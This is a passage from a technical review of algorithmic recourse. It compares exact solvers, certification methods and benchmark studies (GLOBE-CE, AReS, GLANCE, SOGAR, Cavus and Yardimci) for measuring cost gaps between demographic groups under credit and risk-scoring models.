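For a linear model whose features vary continuously and can all be changed freely, the minimum straight-line cost is the person's shortfall in score divided by the length of the model's weight vector. For the rejected loan applicant, who was 12 points short under weights of 1 and 2, this gives $12/\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} \approx 5.4$. Ley and colleagues derive a version in which changing each feature has its own cost. Everyone's shortfall is divided by the same number, so the cost gap between groups is the difference in their mean shortfalls divided by that number. When features change in steps or some changes are not allowed, auditors can use the integer program of Ustun and colleagues.

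*Tree ensembles*, which are common in credit scoring and other work with tabular data, combine the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree splits features at fixed thresholds, so the ensemble divides the possible records into boxes and gives every record in a box the same decision. The minimum recourse cost is the distance to the nearest accepted box that the person is permitted to reach. The number of boxes may be enormous, but a solver can rule out many at once by proving that they are all farther away than the best one found so far.

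Parmentier and Vidal's solver, OCEAN, took an average of 0.5 to 3 seconds per person for ensembles of 100 trees, and less than two minutes in the most complex cases they tested. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) compares OCEAN with a newer solver, CPCF, on ten datasets with 5 to 57 features. For one common type of ensemble with 100 trees, CPCF's median time ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds per person, depending on the dataset. At those speeds, an audit of 1,000 rejected people would take about 24 minutes to a little over three hours. Both solvers found a provably minimum cost within the 900-second limit in more than 99% of cases. A solver stopped early still gives the lowest cost it has found and a lower bound, which are all the auditor needs for the range above.

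The method of Khouna, Ferry and Vidal extracts and indexes the boxes once, in advance, then looks up the nearest accepted box for each person. On data used to predict reoffending, preparing an ensemble of 100 trees took 0.2 seconds and finding exact costs for 1,000 people took another 1.4 seconds. On credit-risk data, the times were 0.9 and 17.6 seconds. Preparation is the bottleneck for larger models. It took almost two hours for an ensemble of 1,000 deeper trees trained on breast cancer data.

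A budgeted version of the method stops after extracting a set number of boxes, which leaves part of the space unexplored. For each person, the distance to the nearest known accepted box is an upper bound on the minimum cost. An undiscovered accepted box cannot be closer than the edge of the unexplored space, so the smaller of these two distances is a lower bound. If the known box is at least as close as the unexplored space, its distance is the exact minimum. With a limit of one million boxes, preparation for the breast cancer model took three minutes, and every cost was still certified as the minimum. An auditor could average the upper and lower bounds separately within each group and put these averages into the formula for the gap.

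*Neural networks* are harder. Many are built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Each unit can be on or off, so 20 units have up to $2^{20}$ combinations (about a million). Each combination makes the network a different linear model. Checking properties of such networks exactly is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, calculated minimum costs for networks with two layers of ten units. They first work out which units cannot switch on or off within a given distance of the person, so the solver considers both states only for the remaining units. At this size, their approach was faster than a standard local search and found shorter distances. The method guarantees the minimum in theory, but in larger networks, rounding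 problems in the solver sometimes led to missing or unnecessarily distant counterfactuals. An auditor of a larger network would therefore need to check that each result is accepted and is the closest.

Bounds are more practical for larger networks. Neural network verifiers replace each undecided unit with a simpler range of outputs that includes all its real ones, as *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) explains. If this more permissive network accepts nothing within a certain cost, the real network doesn't either, so that cost is a valid lower bound. When the simplification is too loose to prove anything useful, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. More splitting tightens the bounds but takes longer, so an auditor with limited computing time may be left with a range for the gap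 that still includes zero.

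## Exact audits of credit models

With a linear model, an auditor can find each rejected person's minimum recourse cost exactly, which rules out the variation between search methods that Cavus and Yardimci found. In their audit, the gap in distance between groups differed significantly across the three search methods (p = 0.014) but not across types of model (p = 0.058), although the two p-values are fairly close.

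### The integer program

Ustun and colleagues audit linear models with an *integer program*, an optimization problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers, here a 1 or 0 for taking or not taking each possible change. The auditor lists the permitted changes to each feature, such as extra savings in steps of $500, and calculates the cost of each one in advance. The solver then chooses at most one change per feature. If $w_j$ is the model's weight on feature $j$ and $a_j$ is the change to that feature, the choices must satisfy

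$$\sum_j w_j a_j \ \ge\ \text{the person's shortfall in score}.$$

Among all the combinations that satisfy this, the solver finds the one with the lowest cost.

The hypothetical loan applicant is 12 points short of approval, and the model gives her 1 point per $1,000 of income and 2 points per $1,000 of savings. Suppose the cost is the largest percentile shift in any one feature, and that a $1,000 raise would move her from the 45th percentile of income to the 50th, and a $2,000 raise to the 55th.

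| Raise | Extra savings | Points gained | Percentile shifts (income, savings) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6,000 | 12 | 0, 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $1,000 | $5,500 | 12 | 0.05, 0.09 | 0.09 |
| $2,000 | $5,000 | 12 | 0.10, 0.08 | 0.10 |

A small raise combined with slightly lower savings costs less than savings alone. Any raise above $2,000 would move her more than 10 percentiles, so the minimum cost is 0.09 when raises come in steps of $1,000.

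The solver can also prove that a person has no recourse. If the auditor permits a raise of at most $5,000 and at most $3,000 in extra savings, the applicant can gain no more than $5 + 2 \times 3 = 11$ points, so no permitted action works. A search that merely fails to find an action does not prove that none exists. In experiments by Ustun and colleagues, the solver returned a certified minimum or a proof of no recourse in under 0.1 seconds.

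Such a proof depends on the limits the auditor sets. Ustun and colleagues recommend loose limits, so that nobody appears to lack recourse only because the auditor was too strict. Unrealistic changes then show up as high costs. As long as the list includes the largest permitted changes, the size of the steps doesn't affect whether recourse exists, but it can affect the cost. In one of their audits, monthly income had 101 possible values between $0 and $23,000, or steps of about $230. The costs are exact for the listed changes, but finer steps could lower them slightly.

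### What a cost of 0.25 means

As a formula, the *maximum percentile shift* that Ustun and colleagues propose for audits is

$$\text{cost} = \max_j \left| Q_j(x_j + a_j) - Q_j(x_j) \right|,$$

where $Q_j(v)$ is the share of the population whose value for feature $j$ is at most $v$. A minimum cost of 0.25 therefore means that the largest change must be at least 25 percentiles, but it doesn't show how many features have to change. The cost is the same whether the person has to move one feature by 25 percentiles or six.

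A single audit with this cost function shows how many people have recourse under any cap. The auditor counts the people whose minimum cost is at most that cap, such as 0.5 or 0.9. These counts would reveal reversals like those in Black Box 1, where the group that appears worse off changes with the cap.

Measuring cost by percentile shift makes rare yes-or-no assets look easy to acquire, because the cost of getting one equals the share of applicants who have it. Getting a guarantor costs 0.05 if 5% of applicants have one, and 0.50 if half do. Suppose that 5% have a guarantor and 40% have a telephone, and that rejected women need a guarantor while rejected men need a telephone. An exact audit would report costs of 0.05 for women and 0.40 for men, with no search error, even if guarantors were much harder to find than telephones.

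### Three experiments on credit data

Ustun and colleagues first examined *regularization*, a training penalty that keeps a model's weights small. The kind they used pushes many weights to zero, so a stronger penalty leaves the model with fewer features. They trained nine logistic regression models on data on 30,000 credit card customers, varying only the strength of the penalty. The permitted actions could change spending, payments and education, but education could only increase.

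Test error barely changed, but the median cost of recourse nearly doubled, from 0.20 to 0.39, and some people lost recourse altogether. The 0.39 median excludes those people, and counting their costs as infinite could only raise it. The researchers reran the audit with different permitted changes and traced the lack of recourse to one feature that nobody could change: whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan. They suggest replacing it with a record of recent defaults. The experiment shows that a routine choice in training can substantially alter recourse while hardly affecting accuracy, though it does not compare demographic groups.

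The second experiment imitates a problem in US credit scoring. Young adults often lack the credit history to qualify for loans, so the training data include too few of them. Using the Give Me Some Credit dataset, Ustun and colleagues trained one model on 112,500 people and another on only the 98,120 who were at least 35. They set each model's threshold so that it approved 10% of people overall. Among young adults, the median cost was 0.14 under the model trained on everyone and 0.66 under the model trained only on people 35 and over, which means that half of the young adults with recourse under the second model had to move some feature by at least 66 percentiles. Costs differed less between the models for other ages.

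The 10% approval rate applies to the whole population, not to each age group. The model trained without young adults may well have approved fewer of them, so the result doesn't show unequal costs at equal acceptance rates. It also compares one group's costs under two models, so it doesn't measure a cost gap between groups under the same model.

The weights of the two models suggest why costs rose. Both models favor older applicants, and nobody can change their age. In the model trained on everyone, one fewer payment 30 to 59 days late adds as many points as being 13 years older. In the model trained without young adults, it adds only as many as being 7 years older, so young adults have to change more to make up for their age. An ordinary accuracy check might not have revealed the problem. In cross-validation, the model trained without young adults was slightly better at ranking good borrowers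 above bad ones, scoring 0.710 compared with 0.693, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The weights also cast doubt on the low figure of 0.14. Both models give people a higher score for having had a payment that was 60 to 89 days late. In the model trained on everyone, one such payment raises the score as much as being 22 years older, and the changes that Ustun and colleagues list for a 28-year-old under this model include going from no such payments to one. The cost is a correct minimum because this change is permitted, but no sensible adviser would recommend paying late. Excluding the change could only raise the costs, perhaps by different amounts under the two models.

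The third experiment comes closest to a test for recourse bias, because it compares women and men under the same model. Ustun and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on German credit data for 1,000 people without using gender as an input. The minimum cost of recourse still differed between men and women with the same true outcome and similar predicted risk. The researchers chart these differences but do not state an average gap. Dividing the data by gender, outcome and risk also leaves few people in each group.

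People with the same predicted risk can face different recourse costs. In a linear model, they have the same shortfall in score but may have different ways to make it up. For instance, someone who already has a guarantor cannot gain points by finding one. Leaving gender out of the model may not have removed all information about it, because the model uses an indicator for being single, and the original data record sex and marital status in one field. Cavus and Yardimci use that field to compare single men with everyone else.

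A matched woman and man from this audit show how much the comparison still depends on the cost function. The woman could get a loan by requesting $912 over 7 months instead of $7,432 over 36 months and getting a telephone. The man could do so by requesting $3,684 over 21 months instead of $15,857 over 36 months and also getting a telephone. She would give up a larger share of her loan (88%, compared with 77% for him), but he would give up more money ($12,173, compared with $6,520 for her). The solver found both actions exactly, but that doesn't establish whether percentages or dollars better reflect difficulty.

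Search error cannot explain the results of any of the three experiments, but a different cost function could change the size or direction of a gap. The experiments show that these differences can occur in linear credit models. They don't measure how often the differences occur in models that lenders use, because Ustun and colleagues trained all the models themselves on public data.

### Training a model to narrow the gap

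Gupta and colleagues include the cost gap in training, using straight-line distance to the decision boundary as the cost. Their main method modifies a *support vector machine*, a classifier that looks for a boundary with as wide a margin as possible between the classes. If $\bar r_A$ and $\bar r_B$ are the average distances for the two groups' rejected members, the modified training problem is

$$\text{minimize} \quad \text{usual training objective} + \lambda E, \qquad \text{where } |\bar r_A - \bar r_B| \le E.$$

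A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to narrowing the gap. Moving the boundary also changes whom the model rejects, so the method works in rounds. It trains a model, finds the people rejected, recalculates the gap for those people and trains again.

Gupta and colleagues tested the method on samples of 1,000 people from three datasets and 5,000 from the credit card data, keeping a fifth of each sample for testing. They charted the gaps and summarized the change as percentage reductions in the mean gap.

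| Dataset and groups | Linear model, training data | Linear model, test data | Polynomial model, training data | Polynomial model, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, women and men | 80% | 0% | 91% | 23% |
| Credit card, married people and others | 52% | 29% | 51% | 50% |
| COMPAS (reoffending), women and men | 84% | 16% | 99% | 23% |
| Give Me Some Credit, under 35 and older | 90% | 9% | 100% | 55% |

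Accuracy fell by no more than 1%, but most of the improvement did not carry over to new people. On Give Me Some Credit, a gap of 1.00 under the linear model would fall to 0.10 in the training data but only to 0.91 in the test data. A lender that checked only the training data would greatly overestimate the benefit.

The distances for the linear model are exact, but they measure something simpler than the costs in the audits by Ustun and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues allow every feature to change, so a young applicant's shortest route to approval could include becoming older. Freezing some features would not by itself change the ratio between the groups' costs, because it would only shorten the weight vector, and everyone's shortfall is divided by that vector's length. Limits on features and one-way changes can change the ratio, because their effect depends on where a person starts. For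 example, someone who already has the highest level of education cannot improve their score through more education.

For the polynomial model, the formula gives a distance in a transformed space where the curved boundary becomes flat. This distance generally doesn't equal the size of the smallest change to the person's actual features, so the larger reductions in the polynomial columns are in a less meaningful quantity.

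Gupta and colleagues also propose a method for models whose inner workings are unavailable. It approximates the decision boundary with a simple linear model for each person, then retrains the original model with less weight on rejected people who are far from the boundary. The approximation reintroduces estimation error. The method reduced the gap on test data by 14% to 100%, often more than on the training data. With logistic regression on Give Me Some Credit, the gap fell by 20% in training and 100% in testing. These results suggest that gaps measured on 200 test cases are noisy. Accuracy usually fell by at most 2%, but by about 7% on some data.

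Narrowing the gap in mean costs has another drawback, even when the costs are exact. Suppose a group has two rejected members, with costs of 1 and 5. If the boundary moves 1 unit closer, the first person gets accepted and the second person's cost falls to 4, but the mean cost among rejected members rises from 3 to 4. A training method that penalizes the gap could therefore discourage a change that helps everyone in the disadvantaged group.

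A developer could also equalize the reported costs without changing the model, by recommending actions to the better-off group that are higher-cost than necessary. Gupta and colleagues reject this approach because people can still choose the lower-cost actions. An audit of minimum costs would also expose it.

### Exact and certified audits from 2025 and 2026

A lender can often train many models that are about equally accurate but reject different people. In *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, Jabbari (2026) studied sets of 24 such linear models, using solvers to check who had recourse within a fixed budget. The budget limits how far a person's features can move in straight-line distance, after each feature is divided by its standard deviation. Features such as age stay fixed. On the German credit data, with a budget of 2, people had recourse under 92.5% of the models on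 average. Only 64.4% of people had recourse under all 24, and 57.2% could use a single action that worked for every model. A person whom an exact audit finds to have recourse within the budget could therefore lose it if the lender switched to a similarly accurate model.

Jabbari also compared groups by the share of people who could use one action for all 24 models. On Give Me Some Credit, the gap between people under 40 and older people was 36.7 percentage points at a budget of 5 and 19.6 points at a budget of 10. On COMPAS, the gap between women and men grew from 7.0 to 16.5 points as the budget rose from 1 to 2. These figures come from Jabbari's own search algorithm, but the solver-based results differed by no more than half a point. The gaps suggest that the choice of budget matters on real data as well as in constructed examples, and that a higher budget can widen or narrow a gap. The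 confidence intervals are often wide, so the size of these changes is uncertain.

Exact methods also work on nonlinear credit models. Khouna and colleagues compared solvers for tree ensembles and calculated minimum costs on both the German and the credit card data. They did not compare groups or restrict which features could change, so their results are not audits for recourse bias. They also checked how realistic the lowest-cost records were, using a detector set to flag the most unusual 10% of the training data. Only 68% passed on the German data and 70% on the credit card data. Requiring every record to pass increased the median time per person from about 3 seconds to about 12 or 13. A group audit could add this requirement with a manageable increase in computing time.

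*Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that certifies whether recourse exists for whole regions of possible people, such as everyone of a given age and gender, including people who are not in the data. The method relies on Farkas' lemma, which implies that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some combination of them produces a contradiction. The earlier proof about the loan applicant found such a contradiction, since the limits on her raise and savings allow at most 11 points and she needs 12. The same sum rules out recourse for anyone with those limits who is more than 11 points short. The solver searches for the largest region in which such a contradiction holds for everyone.

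The researchers applied the method to linear models and divided possible applicants into regions by characteristics that people cannot change. On data about home equity loans, they certified that everyone had recourse in 54.2% of 155 regions. An auditor who checked only the people in the training data would have reported this for 91.6% of the regions, wrongly clearing 37.4% of all regions. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the same shortcut wrongly cleared 12.0% of 715 regions, and nobody had recourse in 18.3% of the regions. Some of the people missed are hypothetical, with combinations of features that may never appear among real applicants, so these percentages don't measure how many borrowers a lender would shut out.

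Because the method needs only the model and a description of the population, Lawless and colleagues could also audit a published scoring system without access to the data behind it. The Pennsylvania Sentencing Risk Assessment Instrument adds up points to predict whether an offender will commit another crime, and a score below 5 counts as low risk. They held age and gender fixed and let criminal history change freely, as long as it stayed logically consistent. They found two groups, including men aged 21 to 25, who could not be rated low risk whatever their criminal history. This finding does not depend on any cost function, but the method gives no costs to compare for people who do have recourse.

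## Benchmark comparisons of methods that estimate recourse cost

An exact solver calculates the minimum recourse cost for each rejected person, but it does not summarize what a whole group would have to do. Many exact solvers also need the model's internal details, which an outside auditor may not have. Researchers have therefore built methods that need only the model's decisions, and they rank these methods on public datasets by coverage and mean cost. These benchmarks can show that a method overstates costs, but most cannot show whether it does so more for one group than another, because they report one figure for all rejected people together.

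### How GLOBE-CE works

GLOBE-CE, the method of Ley and colleagues, searches for a direction of change, such as "more savings and slightly more income", that would get many people a favourable decision. The size of the change can differ from person to person.

1. Draw many random directions and scale them so that each change has the same cost, which was 2 in the benchmark.
2. Apply each change to all the rejected people, and keep the one that gets the most of them accepted.
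3. For each person, try smaller and larger multiples of that change, and record the smallest one that reverses the decision.

The benchmark divides each numerical feature into ten equal bands and assigns a cost of 1 to crossing one band or changing one category. Multiples go up to 5, so no recommendation can cost more than 10. The dGLOBE-CE variant keeps three directions, chosen to cover as many people as possible between them.

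GLOBE-CE multiplies changes, which has an obvious meaning for savings but not for categories. It codes a category as a row of zeros with a single 1, adds the change to that row and picks the category with the highest total. Ley and colleagues prove that this always produces if-then rules with a single target category, and that increasing the multiple only adds starting categories to them. On German credit data, for instance, moving people from three account statuses to a fourth got 81.2% of them accepted at a cost of 1. Adding changes to telephone and employment raised coverage to 93.9% and the mean cost to 1.12.

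### Why a fixed direction gives only an upper bound

The third step finds the lowest-cost change that achieves recourse along one direction. A person's minimum recourse cost is the lowest cost across all permitted directions, so it is equal to or lower than the cost GLOBE-CE finds.

With a flat decision boundary and straight-line distance, the error has a simple form. If the chosen direction is at an angle $\theta$ to the shortest route, a person with minimum cost $r_i$ gets a found cost of

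$$c_i = \frac{r_i}{\cos\theta}.$$

Searching in a direction 60 degrees from the shortest path to a flat decision boundary doubles every cost. The ratio between two groups' mean costs stays correct if both groups use the same direction, but not if the auditor searches each group separately and happens to draw a better direction for one. Ley and colleagues therefore recommend testing the same random directions on both groups, which solves the problem when the boundary is flat.

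It doesn't solve the problem when the decision boundary isn't straight. Suppose a lender approves anyone with an income of at least $60,000 or savings of at least $10,000, and we measure recourse costs in thousands of dollars.

| Rejected applicant | Minimum cost | Cost if only savings may change | Cost if only income may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with $40,000 income and $8,000 savings | 2 | 2 | 20 |
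| Woman with $57,000 income and $2,000 savings | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Gap (man minus woman) | −1 | −6 | 17 |

At a cost of 3, more savings gets the man accepted and more income gets the woman accepted. If GLOBE-CE compares these two directions at that cost, it selects the one that gets more applicants accepted. If most rejected applicants resemble the man, it selects savings and overstates the cost for people like the woman. Searching men and women separately would fix this example, but the same error can occur within either group if it contains both kinds of applicant.

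### The 2023 comparison with AReS

Ley and colleagues compared GLOBE-CE with AReS, which describes recourse through if-then rules, and with Fast AReS, a quicker version from *Global Counterfactual Explanations* (2022). They used four datasets and three types of model: neural networks, boosted trees and logistic regression. The results for two of the neural networks show two different problems with interpreting the figures.

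| Method | HELOC (home equity loans): coverage | Mean cost | Default Credit (credit cards): coverage | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AReS | 5.4% | 1.0 | 7.2% | 1.0 |
| Fast AReS | 52% | 5.5 | 99.8% | 4.2 |
| GLOBE-CE | 93% | 4.3 | 98.5% | 1.3 |

On HELOC, AReS has the lowest mean cost in the column, 1.0, which is also the lowest cost an AReS rule can have, since every rule moves at least one feature by at least one band. AReS found recourse only for the 1 in 19 people who needed a single move, while GLOBE-CE's mean of 4.3 includes many people who are farther from acceptance, so we can't tell from the two means which method finds lower-cost actions.

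On Default Credit, Fast AReS and GLOBE-CE both cover nearly everyone, so differences in who they cover can hardly explain the difference of 2.9 in average cost. The 1.5% of people whom GLOBE-CE missed would need costs of about 190 each to account for it, and the dataset's 23 features do not allow changes that large. Fast AReS must therefore have overstated costs by nearly 3 bands on average for the people both methods covered.

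The logistic regression results on HELOC show the effect of coarse bands on real data. GLOBE-CE covered everyone at a mean cost of 0.5, half the lowest cost an AReS rule can have.

GLOBE-CE also has visible errors. With boosted trees on German credit data, it covered 95% of people using one direction, while dGLOBE-CE covered 83% using three. Adding directions to the best single one cannot reduce coverage, so the drop suggests that the two runs drew different random directions. If the draw alone can change coverage by 12 percentage points, it could produce or hide a difference in coverage between groups.

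The comparison also puts AReS at somewhat of a disadvantage. Ley and colleagues wrote their own implementation and evaluated it on runs of under three hours, while GLOBE-CE took seconds. On HELOC, AReS needed more than 18 hours to match the coverage that Fast AReS reached in five minutes. The comparison is fair evidence about speed, but weaker evidence about how good AReS's rules can be.

These figures aren't broken down by sex or any other grouping, so they don't show whether Fast AReS's error of nearly 3 on Default Credit would cancel out when groups are compared. The researchers deliberately left groups out to make the task harder for the algorithms. They checked costs against known minimums only for a linear model, which is the easiest case for a single direction.

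### Whether AReS could beat an exact solver

A benchmark can also mislead by measuring a cost that some of the methods were not designed to minimize. In Rawal and Lakkaraju's original experiments, AReS had lower mean costs on logistic regression models than the integer program of Ustun and colleagues, which finds a certified minimum. A conference reviewer of their paper called this result "misleading and incorrect". The reviewer argued that no method can beat an optimal one and that the solver had probably been given too coarse a set of steps.

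Rawal and Lakkaraju replied that the reason was a difference in cost measures, not the steps. The solver had minimized a percentile shift, while their table reported their own measure of feature cost. When they compared the two methods by percentile shift, the solver's costs were about 8% to 10% lower than those of AReS, as theory requires.

This can happen with the hypothetical loan applicant, because saving $6,000 more is the action with her smallest percentile shift but also moves her the most bands. A solver that minimizes percentile shifts would choose that action, and its result in a table of bands moved would be three times the minimum.

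The reply explains the table and concedes the reviewer's main point. An exact minimum is a minimum only under its own cost function, and AReS does worse under that function. The reviewer kept the paper's score unchanged and asked for its limits to be stated more clearly. Another reviewer objected to the claim that AReS consistently found the most accurate and lowest-cost recourse. The paper's table supports this objection. For a neural network on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, AReS worked for 98.72% of people, while a version of the exact solver adapted to nonlinear models had a higher cost but worked for 99.67%.

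### GLANCE

In *GLANCE*, Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues (2026) return to fixed actions. They object that a direction does not tell people how far to go, and that letting each person go a different distance produces a long list of actions. For one model of reoffending, GLOBE-CE's output amounted to 67 separate actions.

GLANCE finds a small set of actions, four in the main benchmark. It first sorts the rejected people into many small clusters and generates several different actions that work for the center of each cluster. It then repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, measuring closeness as the distance between their centers plus the distance between their average actions. People with different records can therefore end up in the same cluster if similar changes would help them. When four clusters remain, GLANCE picks the action from each that gets the most people accepted, and each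 person can use the lowest-cost action of the four that works for them.

The benchmark covers five datasets and three types of model, with every method limited to four actions.

| Dataset and model | Fast AReS | GLOBE-CE | GLANCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, neural network | 12.2% at cost 1.03 | 47.2% at cost 20.4 | 99.9% at cost 11.2 |
| HELOC, logistic regression | 9.2% at cost 1.12 | 99.9% at cost 0.66 | 100% at cost 1.55 |
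| Default Credit, neural network | 18.9% at cost 1.00 | 81.2% at cost 3.76 | 100% at cost 1.20 |
| German Credit, boosted trees | 51.3% at cost 1.00 | 77.1% at cost 2.52 | 100% at cost 1.06 |

Kavouras and colleagues say that one method *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both coverage and cost and better on one of them. GLANCE dominated its competitors in 41 of 72 comparisons and was dominated in one. It dominated Fast AReS in only 1 of 15, because a method that covers 10% of people at a cost of 1 is almost impossible to dominate. The researchers therefore also ran GLANCE with its coverage capped, and its costs were then lower than every competitor's. Matching coverage in this way avoids the selection problem in the HELOC column of the earlier benchmark.

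In the second row, by contrast, GLOBE-CE's mean cost is less than half of GLANCE's, at almost the same coverage. The model in that row is linear, which suits GLOBE-CE. The method that is better overall can still have the larger error on a particular model.

The same method also gets very different results in the two benchmarks. With a neural network on HELOC, GLOBE-CE covered 93% of people at a cost of 4.3 in the 2023 benchmark, but 47% at a cost of 20.4 in this one. Across the five splits of the data, its coverage had a standard deviation of 45 percentage points. The two benchmarks used different networks, and the limit of four actions removes GLOBE-CE's main advantage. A published mean cost is therefore a poor guide to how large a method's error will be in a new audit.

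GLANCE's last step prioritizes coverage over cost. Kavouras and colleagues say it may select an action that works for 100% of people at a mean cost of 2.3 over one that works for 98% at a cost of 1. This is reasonable for a lender that wants to help everybody. But when an auditor compares groups, a few hard cases in one group could more than double the cost recorded for the rest of its members, unless one of the other actions suits them.

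### SOGAR

Each method so far returns a single result, and its settings determine the balance between coverage and cost. *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (Chatzis, Liartis and colleagues, 2026) presents SOGAR, a method that returns the *Pareto front*, the set of recourse summaries for which neither cost nor failures can be reduced without increasing the other.

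A SOGAR summary is a small decision tree. It sorts rejected people by up to three yes-or-no questions and gives everyone who reaches the same end point, or *leaf*, the same action. SOGAR lists every permitted action that changes up to three features, and these can number more than 100,000. It calculates in advance what each action would cost each person and whether it would reverse their rejection. It measures cost by the maximum percentile shift, as Ustun and colleagues do.

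It then builds the trees from the bottom up. Suppose the best options for one leaf are a total cost of 2 with three failures or a cost of 5 with none, and for its neighbor a cost of 1 with two failures or a cost of 4 with none. Joining the leaves gives four combinations:

| | Neighbor: cost 1, two failures | Neighbor: cost 4, no failures |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf: cost 2, three failures | Cost 3, five failures | Cost 6, three failures |
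| Leaf: cost 5, no failures | Cost 6, two failures | Cost 9, no failures |

SOGAR can discard the combination with a cost of 6 and three failures because another has the same cost and only two failures. Nothing added higher up the tree could make the discarded combination better than the other, so dropping it never loses an optimal summary. Discarding such combinations at each level keeps the calculation manageable, and it took between 26 seconds and 21 minutes in the main experiments.

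To compare SOGAR with methods that give a single answer, Chatzis and colleagues pick the SOGAR summary with the lowest score, which is the mean cost plus the share of people for whom the action fails. SOGAR scored better than five earlier methods across four datasets and three types of model, including LightGBM boosted trees.

| Dataset | SOGAR: mean cost | SOGAR: failures | GLANCE: mean cost | GLANCE: failures |
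|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee attrition | 0.30 | 7% | 0.62 | 8% |
| German Credit | 0.11 | 3% | 0.52 | under 1% |
| Bank marketing | 0.19 | 6% | 0.71 | under 1% |
| Adult (income) | 0.35 | 17% | 0.93 | under 1% |

On the attrition data, SOGAR is better on both cost and coverage. On the Adult data, it has a much lower cost but leaves one person in six without working recourse. It still gets the better score there because the score treats a percentile point of effort as equal to a percentage point of failures. The comparison also repeats the problem in the dispute over AReS. SOGAR minimizes percentile shifts directly, whereas GLANCE's own benchmark counts bands, so some of the extra cost GLANCE appears to have may come from the change of measure.

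SOGAR also computes mean cost differently from the other benchmarks. It averages over everyone who receives an action, even if the action fails, while GLOBE-CE and GLANCE average only over people whose recourse works. A SOGAR summary can therefore reach a very low mean cost by giving most people an easy action that fails.

SOGAR guarantees the best summary of a given size, but not the minimum recourse cost for each person. Everyone in a leaf shares the same action, and on the Adult data each leaf must contain at least 500 people. When Chatzis and colleagues allowed actions to change only two features instead of three, failures on the Adult data rose from 17% to 44%. The model and the people were the same, so the whole increase came from the format of the summary.

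### Comparing women and men along the whole front

Chatzis and colleagues also used SOGAR to compare groups, which the other two benchmarks did not do. Their model for the Adult data, which predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, gave an unfavorable prediction to 86.5% of women and 55.1% of men. SOGAR produced 4,142 summaries for the people with unfavorable predictions. In 96.4% of them, the sum of cost and failures was higher for women, by 0.093 on average. Failures accounted for 0.070 of this and cost for 0.023. Results on new data were similar.

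The researchers conclude that the gap reflects the model's decision boundary, not the choice of trade-off. They add that methods such as GLOBE-CE and GLANCE would understate the gap because they aim for few failures, and the gap is narrow at the low-failure end of the front.

The first half of that argument is sound, since a gap in nearly every summary cannot come from picking a convenient one. But all 4,142 summaries describe the same people and the same model under the same limits on tree size, so they are not independent evidence, and a limit that suits men better would affect all of them. SOGAR also minimizes totals for everyone together, and 56% of those people are men. Exact individual costs would show whether women's minimum costs are also higher.

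Whether other methods understate the gap depends on which summaries matter. Averaged over the front, the recommended actions fail for 67% of women and 60% of men, so the typical summary does not help most people of either sex, and nobody would adopt it as advice. Among summaries with few failures, the actions fail less often for women but generally cost them more. An auditor interested in the cost of recourse that works should give these summaries the most weight, even though they show a smaller gap.

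### The study by Cavus and Yardimci

The most direct evidence on whether search methods affect group comparisons comes from Cavus and Yardimci (November 2026), who applied three search methods to the same models. They used five datasets: German Credit, Taiwanese credit cards, HELOC, Give Me Some Credit and Adult. They compared single men with everyone else in German Credit, women with men in two of the other datasets, younger with older people in one, and people with shorter and longer credit histories in one. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression, a random forest of 100 trees and a gradient boosting model. They generated 3,357 counterfactuals in total.

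The three searches work differently:

- *What-If* returns the closest accepted record in the data.
- *NICE* starts from a nearby accepted record and copies its values into the rejected person's record one feature at a time, trying to change as few features as possible.
- *MOC* uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters and combines candidate records and keeps the ones that no other candidate beats on every goal. The goals include closeness, few changes and resemblance to real data. Cavus and Yardimci then took the closest of the final candidates.

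The study measures three gaps between groups. The first is in distance, on a scale where changing the category of one feature out of 20 counts as 0.05. The second is in the number of features changed. The third is in how far the new record's predicted score lies from the threshold, which measures how safely the person passes rather than how much effort they need. The study tests whether each gap differs across model types, search methods and fairness interventions.

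| What varies | Distance | Features changed | Margin past the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of model | p = 0.058 | p = 0.836 | p = 0.289 |
| Search method | p = 0.014 | p = 0.074 | p = 0.004 |
| Fairness intervention | p = 0.002 | p = 0.706 | p = 0.580 |

MOC's gaps in distance and in the number of features changed were close to zero on all five datasets, while What-If's gaps were significantly larger. Cavus and Yardimci conclude that the search method, not the type of model, is the main source of unequal recourse, and that MOC is the "most equitable" method. The evidence about models is weaker than this suggests, because a p-value of 0.058 does not show that model type has no effect. Individual results can also differ a lot between models. On the Taiwanese data, the gap was 0.78 features with logistic regression and 0.15 with gradient boosting.

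Cavus and Yardimci's results on fairness interventions also need careful interpretation. *Uniform resampling*, which evens out group sizes, widened the mean distance gap to 0.0125, slightly more than reweighting did. On German Credit, which has 20 features, that gap is a quarter of the distance added by changing one category. They suggest that these interventions move the decision boundary into regions with little data on the disadvantaged group, but they did not test this.

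The researchers prefer *preferential resampling*, which duplicates or drops people near the decision boundary. The gap in margin fell from 0.200 to 0.093, and the gap in changed features fell to 0.144. But these are the two measures on which the interventions did not differ significantly. Preferential resampling also overcorrected some predictions. On the Adult data, it brought women's rate of favorable predictions from about a third of men's rate to close to equal. But among people who actually earned more than $50,000, women became 1.6 to 1.8 times as likely as men to get a favorable prediction. That ratio had been 0.91 to 0.93, which the researchers consider fair.

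### Whether one search method is more equitable

If the three methods were applied to the same people, any difference in their gaps came from search error. Cavus and Yardimci did not compute the minimum costs, so the near-zero gap under MOC has two possible explanations. The true gap may be close to zero, and What-If added error for the disadvantaged group. Or the true gap may be larger, and MOC's errors shrank the measured gap.

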